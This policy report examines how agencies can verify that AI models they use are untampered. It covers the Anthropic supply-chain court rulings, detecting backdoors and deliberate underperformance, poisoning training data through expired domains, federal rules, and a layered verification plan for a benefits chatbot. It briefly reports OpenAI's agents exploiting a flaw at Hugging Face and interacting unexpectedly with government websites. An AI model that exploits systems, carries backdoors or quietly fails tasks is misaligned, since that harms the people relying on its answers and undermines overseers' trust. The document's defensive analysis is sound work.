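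### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws that define supply chain risk differently, and Anthropic challenged the designation under each law in a separate court.

Section 3252 of Title 10, the part of the U.S. Code that covers the armed forces, addresses the risk that an adversary might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. The interference can happen at any stage from design to maintenance, and its purpose must be to spy on the system, disable it or make it work less well. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled that Anthropic did not meet this definition. She read the law as covering covert acts and hacks, not a company's open position on contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

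The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader, covering "any person", not just an adversary, who might "manipulate" a product's design or operation and so stop it from doing its job. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld Anthropic's exclusion under this law by two votes to one. The majority held that motive is irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

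| | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Must the act be hostile or covert? | Yes, according to Judge Lin | No, according to the D.C. Circuit majority |
| Result for Anthropic | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld |

The majority accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and considered this enough even if the company has no "kill switch". On that reading, a supplier could count as a supply chain risk for training its model to refuse certain tasks and saying so publicly. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage" and should therefore cover only acts that are intentionally subversive and deceptive.

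Henderson's reading is much closer to what security specialists mean by tampering. A restriction that the supplier has disclosed may make a product unsuitable, but the customer knows about it and can buy something else. The D.C. Circuit also wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, and neither court found that Anthropic had secretly altered a model, so the two courts disagreed less than the headlines suggest.

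Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the Pentagon can continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

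### What evidence could settle the technical question?

Inspectors could find out fairly easily whether Anthropic can reach a model that the Pentagon is running. They would check whether the machines accept outside connections, whose accounts can administer them, and what the access logs contain. They could also compare the hash of the weights on the server with the one recorded when the Pentagon approved the model. To find out whether anyone had altered the copy in memory, they could recalculate a sample of past answers on a separate machine. The Pentagon and its contractors could do all this without Anthropic's cooperation.

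New versions are harder to check, but Anthropic is open about its restrictions, so testers could concentrate on surveillance and autonomous weapons. If the new version secretly failed a tenth of the tasks in one of these areas, a set of 50 would include at least one such failure more than 99 per cent of the time. Giving the old version the same tasks would help testers distinguish deliberate failures from ordinary mistakes.

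A backdoor triggered by a rare phrase could still escape detection. But Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts or send a signal to the deployed model, so it would have to guess months in advance which words would identify the operation it wanted to disrupt. Training the model to do poor work on a whole subject would be easier, but testers could also detect that more easily.

The Pentagon could strengthen these tests by asking for records of how Anthropic trained each version and by letting auditors examine the model's internal activity. It could also keep using a version it had already tested while it spent a few weeks testing an update. That delay would do far less harm than never updating, since a model that never changed would quickly fall behind. The D.C. Circuit raised this concern when it objected that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

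Technical tests can show what a company's leaders are able to do and how likely the Pentagon would be to notice, but not what those leaders would do in a future disagreement. The same tests would be just as useful for assessing the suppliers that replace Anthropic.

### OpenAI's agents and government websites

AI agents can also affect federal information from outside the government. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026). The company's chief executive described an "extensive and ongoing review" of how its agents had used the internet during training and evaluation.

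Interacting with a website can mean reading a page, submitting a form or exploiting a flaw, which OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face two months earlier. Only the last two could alter an agency's records or what it publishes. There is no public evidence that the agents changed any content on the government sites. The agencies could check by comparing their pages and databases with earlier backups, and OpenAI could compare its record of the agents' actions with the agencies' server logs.

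A falsehood inserted into a government site could do more damage than the same falsehood elsewhere. Search engines and chatbots reasonably treat an agency's website as reliable, so they might repeat a false eligibility rule to people who never visited the site. Restricting a chatbot to official pages, normally a sensible precaution, would not protect it from the error.

### Has an adversary altered a federal model?

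There is no publicly known case of an adversary altering an AI model that a US federal agency was using. The published warnings about Grok concern how easily it can be manipulated, and the government's case against Anthropic concerned what the company might do. Judge Lin found that before the February 2026 dispute, Anthropic had worked with many federal agencies for years without any documented supply chain concern.

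This is only weak evidence that it has never happened. The government would probably classify an attack on an intelligence agency's model, and officials could easily mistake a small bias for an ordinary error. Proving an alteration also requires something to compare the model with. An agency that never recorded the hash of its model's weights, or never kept earlier versions of its system prompt, might suspect tampering but be unable to confirm it.

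## What do the rules require, and what would full verification take?

Federal rules do little to make agencies or vendors keep the records needed to confirm tampering, such as hashes and earlier prompts. Most require vendors to describe their models and promise to report problems, but almost none require proof that the model in use is the one the agency approved.

### What civilian agencies must ask for

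The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets policy for federal agencies on the White House's behalf. Its general rules for AI are in two April 2025 memoranda, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. Agencies have to test "high-impact" AI before they use it and monitor it afterwards. According to Public Citizen's *OMB Urged (Again) to Suspend Federal Use of Grok AI*, a letter from a coalition of advocacy groups, an agency has to stop using a system if it can't properly reduce the risks, and any AI it buys has to meet the same standard. Tests provide evidence of how a model behaves, but they don't prove that nobody has changed it.

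In its letter, the coalition objected to a September 2025 deal in which GSA made Grok available to every agency until March 2027 for 42 cents per agency. It asked OMB to suspend Grok and publish any safety tests. The coalition was concerned about accuracy and bias, but publishing the results would also help detect tampering, because outsiders could repeat the tests later and look for changes.

In December 2025, OMB added rules on political slant. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, as an executive order had required that July. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model such as a model card, instructions for users, and a way to report biased answers. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures,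 and the memo lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

An agency can ask for more, particularly if the model will serve the public. It can request the system prompt, details of any training done abroad, changes made to satisfy a foreign government, and any prompts or filters that a reseller added. A dishonest reseller could leave out a prompt it had added, and nothing in the memo would expose the omission. Lawfare notes that even the rule against bias is hard to enforce, because a model's answers to the same prompt vary.

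Vought advises agencies not to make vendors disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. This needn't prevent verification, because a hash identifies a set of weights without revealing them. A vendor could supply a hash with its test results, and the agency would know which version the results apply to.

The memo has two large gaps. It encourages but doesn't require national security systems to follow its rules, and agencies don't have to apply them to models they get under a free, open-source licence, though they should check such models before use.

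### GSA's contract clause

The newest binding terms are in a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. It covers GSA contracts for chatbots, AI agents and similar products that process government data, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that it can make before formal rulemaking. According to Koses (2026) in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, such a change stays in force until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulations, and contracting officers decide whether to add it to existing contracts.

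The clause's most useful provision lets the government test the model itself. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that agencies may run automated assessments of bias, truthfulness and safety, and may suspend the model at any time. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, adds that the tests can cover the system as users receive it, so the vendor can't insist on a separate demonstration copy. An agency that repeated the same tests every week would have a decent chance of noticing a broad change, but would probably miss a change to one answer in 10,000.

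Contractors also have to report certain changes within seven days of identifying them, such as one that makes answers materially less truthful or weakens the model's safeguards. The June draft had asked for 30 days' notice before any planned material change, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). Under the final wording, an agency may hear about a harmful change only after the public has been using the altered model. A vendor also can't report an intruder's changes to its model if it doesn't know about them.

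For AI agents, the contractor must provide a summary of recorded steps, including which model handled a request and which sources it retrieved. Zava notes that the requirement covers only steps the system records. The summary would help an agency spot a substituted model or a falsified page afterward, as long as nobody has tampered with the records.

Contractors show that they comply through subcontract terms, documented checks on suppliers, and "attestations" from subcontractors. These attestations are statements by companies, not hardware attestations.

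Technology companies had complained about the June draft's treatment of open models. Bruce Andrews of Nvidia, quoted by Will, wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." PSC (2026), a trade association for federal contractors, called the obligations on open-weight developers unworkable. The final clause largely follows this argument and passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. This is reasonable, since a company that publishes weights for anyone to download has no contract with the agency. But the agency then has no promise from the model's developer, the only company that knows how it was trained.

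In June, GSA asked the public whether the clause dealt adequately with foreign-controlled models, where changes "could covertly affect Government Data, outputs, or decisions". The final version still depends mainly on disclosure and testing.

FedRAMP, the programme that clears cloud services for federal use, comes closer to requiring proof. Independent assessors check each service against a list of NIST security controls. For services of moderate risk or higher, the list requires tools that detect unauthorised changes to software and information. An assessor could apply this control to a model's weights and system prompt, but the organisation chooses which files the control covers. A FedRAMP authorisation therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the model.

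### Defence and intelligence

The annual defence act that became law on 18 December 2025 gave the Pentagon 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to adopt a security policy for AI. The policy has to cover "model tampering", prompt injection, supply chain attacks and malicious code in model files, and set standards for testing and monitoring, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). The Pentagon also had to report to Congress by 31 August on gaps in its existing protection.

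AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework for contractors that covers risks from insiders, counterfeit parts, poisoned data and tampering. The framework applies to model weights and training data as well as software, and the most capable systems would need protection similar to that of national security systems. However, contractors have no new duties until the Pentagon changes its purchasing rules or takes similar action, and the law sets no deadline for that. The law also requires the Pentagon to weigh the security benefits against how much the framework would slow AI down.

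Neither provision requires a particular method of proof, such as signatures or hardware attestation. The Pentagon could choose one in a separate framework for assessing AI models, which has to include testing procedures and security requirements. That framework isn't due until June 2027, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

Lawfare reports that intelligence agencies must track how effective, safe and trustworthy their AI systems are and develop testing standards based on risk. The act also bars them from using DeepSeek, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*. The ban is a crude provenance rule. An agency can obey it only if it knows where its models came from, because DeepSeek's weights are public and another company can modify them and sell the result under a new name.

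Congress may add a reporting duty. A House Armed Services Committee draft for the 2027 defence act includes a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

### Advice that nobody has to follow

The most specific recommendations are voluntary. In May 2025, the NSA, the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and their partners in Britain, Australia and New Zealand issued joint guidance on AI data (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025). It recommends hashes for datasets, digital signatures that can withstand quantum computers, protected hardware, and a signed record of every change to the data.

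The guidance describes an attack that hashes can prevent. Some training sets are lists of web addresses, and developers download the pages or images themselves. Anyone who buys an expired domain on such a list can change what those developers receive. Buying enough domains to poison a dataset often costs about $1,000, and in one case as little as $60. If the list includes a hash for each item, the developer's software can discard anything that has changed.

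The agencies also suggest that buyers require model makers to certify that their training data contained no *known* compromised material. An honest maker could sign this even if its model were poisoned, because successful poisoning usually goes undetected.

In August 2025, NIST began adapting its security controls to AI through supplements called overlays, and that December it published a draft profile that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. Federal agencies must use the underlying controls, but the overlays and the profile are voluntary.

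NIST also runs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates foreign models. In 2025, CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's models were far more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models. Vendors don't have to pass a CAISI evaluation, and the results can't show why a model behaves as it does.

### What the law asks of social platforms

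American law punishes people who break into a platform's computers, but doesn't require the platform to show that its ranking or moderation model is unaltered. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their users. Publicly traded companies must tell investors about a cyberattack within four business days of deciding it is material. Neither rule helps much until someone discovers the tampering. The TikTok law goes further, but only by restricting foreign ownership and control.

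The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied to platforms of all sizes since February 2024, with extra duties for those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year these large platforms have to assess the risks they pose to elections and public debate, including risks from deliberate manipulation of the service, and pay for an independent audit. They also have to give approved researchers access to data, which might let the researchers detect a skewed feed without relying on the company's word. That access depends on enforcement. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

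Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required makers of new general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training content. Makers of the most powerful models must also protect them against cyberattack and report serious incidents.

The Act's rules for "high-risk" systems are more specific and call for measures against poisoned data and manipulated model components. They cover systems that decide who qualifies for public benefits, but not those that rank social media posts. The rules were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, so buyers can't assume that vendors already comply.

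Neither European law requires a platform to prove which model is ranking posts at a given moment. An annual audit can examine who is allowed to change the model and how the company records changes, but an intruder could alter the model the day after the audit ends.

### A full plan for the benefits chatbot

OMB's memoranda don't bind the state agency that answers the woman with the $200. The agency can still copy the best federal terms into its own contracts and add the checks they lack. If it downloads an open-weight model, compresses it in-house and runs it on a rented server, a full verification plan would have seven steps.

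| Step | Attack it stops | Attack it misses | Do the tools exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Approve one exact version | Lookalike or altered downloads, and backdoors that the tests set off | A backdoor with a trigger nobody guessed | Yes, except for a reliable backdoor scanner |
| 2. Sign everything that shapes an answer | Later changes to the weights, template, settings or prompt | Collusion between the signers, or theft of both keys | Yes |
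| 3. Check the signatures at loading | Files swapped on the server's disk | Changes in memory after loading | Yes, but operators usually have to set up the check |
| 4. Attest the running system | A substituted model, a hidden prompt, or interference by the cloud company's remote administrators | Physical attacks on the hardware, and flaws in approved software | Partly: the hardware is on sale, but the agency has to build a system around it |
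| 5. Control the handbook | A false rule or hidden command added by an outsider or a lone insider | A falsehood that two authorised editors approve | Yes |
| 6. Check a sample of real answers | Changes in memory, and false answers that occur often enough to appear in the sample | Very rare changes | Partly: staff can review answers now, but software for recalculating them is mostly experimental |
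| 7. Report failures and correct answers | A cover-up, and further harm from a known attack | Harm done before anyone notices | Yes: this needs procedures more than software |

Two people who don't report to each other should share the approval. A security officer examines the files, verifies the maker's signature, compares the chat template with the published one and asks for a record of the training data. A benefits specialist then tests the compressed version, asking the same questions about every county to look for a local backdoor. The maker's documents and certificates are useful background, but neither official should accept them in place of a test.

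Both officials then sign one manifest. It contains hashes of the weights, the settings, the chat template, the system prompt and the program that assembles the model's input, and lists the staff who may sign changes to the handbook. Each official keeps a private key on a separate device, and the server accepts a model only with both signatures, so a thief who steals one key can't approve a model. The agency should use NIST's post-quantum signatures from the start to avoid having to sign everything again later.

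When the server starts, it checks the manifest and loads only what matches it. The software has to enforce this, because a rule that relies on employees can fail, as xAI's review process did in May 2025. But an administrator who can replace the checking program can still load an altered model.

Attestation closes most of that gap. Before the agency's web software sends a question, it requests confirmation from the server's hardware that the approved checking program and manifest are in use. This is valuable on a rented server, where the agency would otherwise have to trust the cloud company's administrators. It adds less if the agency owns the machine, because the employees who might misuse their access can probably also reach the hardware.

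The handbook needs its own procedure because it changes far more often than the model. SNAP's income limits and benefit amounts change every October, and some corrections can't wait for a new manifest. One specialist should propose each change, and another should compare it with the official rule before both sign it. The chatbot's software then retrieves only signed pages and records which ones it used. Urgent corrections should also need two signatures, because otherwise an attacker could avoid the second signature by calling a change urgent.

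### Sampling answers and handling failures

If the chatbot gives a million answers a year, a separate machine could recalculate 5 per cent of them, or 50,000. Because checking an answer is faster than writing it, this would add only about 1 to 2 per cent to the computing. If the check wrongly flagged one checked answer in 10,000, staff would have five false alarms a year to investigate. At one in 1,000, they would have about one a week, which is still manageable.

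People also have to read some answers, because a machine with the same backdoor will repeat the same falsehood. A random sample of answers would probably miss a falsehood about one rule, so a reviewer with time for 200 answers should read 20 on each of ten subjects, including cash gifts. If a backdoor falsifies half of the answers about cash gifts, the reviewer will see about ten false ones. Attackers might avoid the ten subjects if they knew them, so the agency should keep the list private and change part of it every month.

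These checks require the agency to store people's questions, which can reveal their income, health and family circumstances. The agency should limit who can read the questions and delete them after a fixed period. The period has to be long enough for an investigation, since a backdoor might go unnoticed for months.

The response to a failed check should depend on how clear the evidence is. A file that doesn't match its hash is clear evidence, so the server should refuse to start and the web page should direct people to the phone line. A recalculated answer that looks wrong may result from rounding, so a second machine should repeat the calculation before anyone shuts the service down. If the mismatch is real, staff should copy the server's memory and logs before restarting it, because reloading the model would restore the right weights but destroy the evidence.

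The agency should tell its security officer, the head of the benefits programme and the supplier about a confirmed failure the same day. Federal contractors have 72 hours to report a material violation of GSA's clause, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, but they report to the government, not to the people who received the answers. The agency also needs to tell the woman with the $200, which it can do only if it kept a way to link the conversation to her, such as a case number or a phone number she chose to leave. It should also promise in advance not to penalise anyone who relied on a false answer from its chatbot.

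### Closed models and vendor secrecy

An agency that rents a closed model can't carry out much of this plan alone. It can sign its own prompt, control the handbook, read answers and repeat its tests. For the rest, it needs the vendor to supply a hash for each version, attest the servers that run it, and let an independent auditor recalculate a sample of answers on the vendor's premises.

None of this would reveal the weights to the agency, so trade secrecy is a weak reason to refuse. The vendor could more reasonably object that attestation might require it to move the model to different hardware, that recalculation requires it to store customers' conversations, and that a single small customer might not be worth the expense. A state agency probably couldn't get these terms alone, but a group of states or GSA might.

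Rescorla recommends ensuring that trusted providers offer both hosted and open-weight models. Open-weight models are clearly better for verification, because the customer can run every check without asking permission. The best closed models are more capable, though, so an agency may reasonably accept weaker verification in return for fewer ordinary mistakes.

### Cost and lock-in

Most of the expense is staff time. Reading 200 answers a month at five minutes each takes about 17 hours. Attestation reduces output by only a few per cent on well-configured hardware, but setting up the hardware takes staff time too. The agency also has to repeat the first four steps whenever it changes the model.

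With a hosted model, the vendor decides when that happens. Zava points out that on 30 September 2026 Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In its clause, GSA asks contractors to make reasonable efforts to give agencies access to a replacement for at least 30 days before a major version is retired, or 15 days for a minor one. But a contractor that resells another company's model may only be able to pass on the vendor's notice. An agency that hasn't prepared its tests could spend the whole period writing them.

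Verification can also make it harder to leave a supplier. Attestation ties the agency to particular chips, and exact recalculation may require identical hardware. The agency can limit the problem by owning its test questions, prompt and handbook, which it can use with any model. Approving a second model would take more work, but it would give the agency something to switch to when a check fails. It would also have helped the agencies that lost Anthropic's models in February 2026.

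When a contract ends, GSA's clause requires the contractor to delete government data and custom-made material, including fine-tuned weights, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. This can destroy evidence, so an agency that may need to investigate later should first obtain a copy, or at least the hashes.

Whether the full plan is worth its cost depends on the size of the service. As a rough estimate, assume that the plan costs $300,000 a year and that each false answer costs a household $500 in lost benefits or repayments. The plan then has to prevent 600 false answers a year to be worth its cost. For a service that gives a million answers a year, that is 0.06 per cent, which a single successful attack could exceed. For an office that gives 5,000, it is 12 per cent, and an attack that large would probably come to light without the plan.

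Reviewing answers and controlling the handbook also catch ordinary mistakes, a benefit the calculation leaves out. These two steps may therefore pay for themselves even if nobody attacks the chatbot.

### Which uses justify the full plan?

The full plan makes sense where a false answer could do serious harm, few people would notice it, and someone has a strong reason to cause one. That includes national benefits phone lines, intelligence estimates, emergency instructions and the ranking model on a large social platform. The ranking model is harder to protect because its input is a stream of strangers' posts, which nobody can approve in advance as they could a handbook.

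Intelligence agencies have the strongest case for full verification. They face the most capable attackers and often can't check a model's answer against a known fact. They also control their own networks, so they can require attested hardware and keep records that no vendor sees.

A small benefits office should start with two-person control of the prompt and handbook, because those are the easiest to alter. It should also record the hashes of the model it tested, check them each time the model starts, and have someone read a few answers each week on the subjects where mistakes would do the most harm. It can put off attestation and recalculation until vendors sell them as standard features.

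An official who uses a chatbot to polish letters needs far less verification, because the official reads each letter before sending it and knows what it was supposed to say. The agency should still know which model is being used and keep a record of changes.
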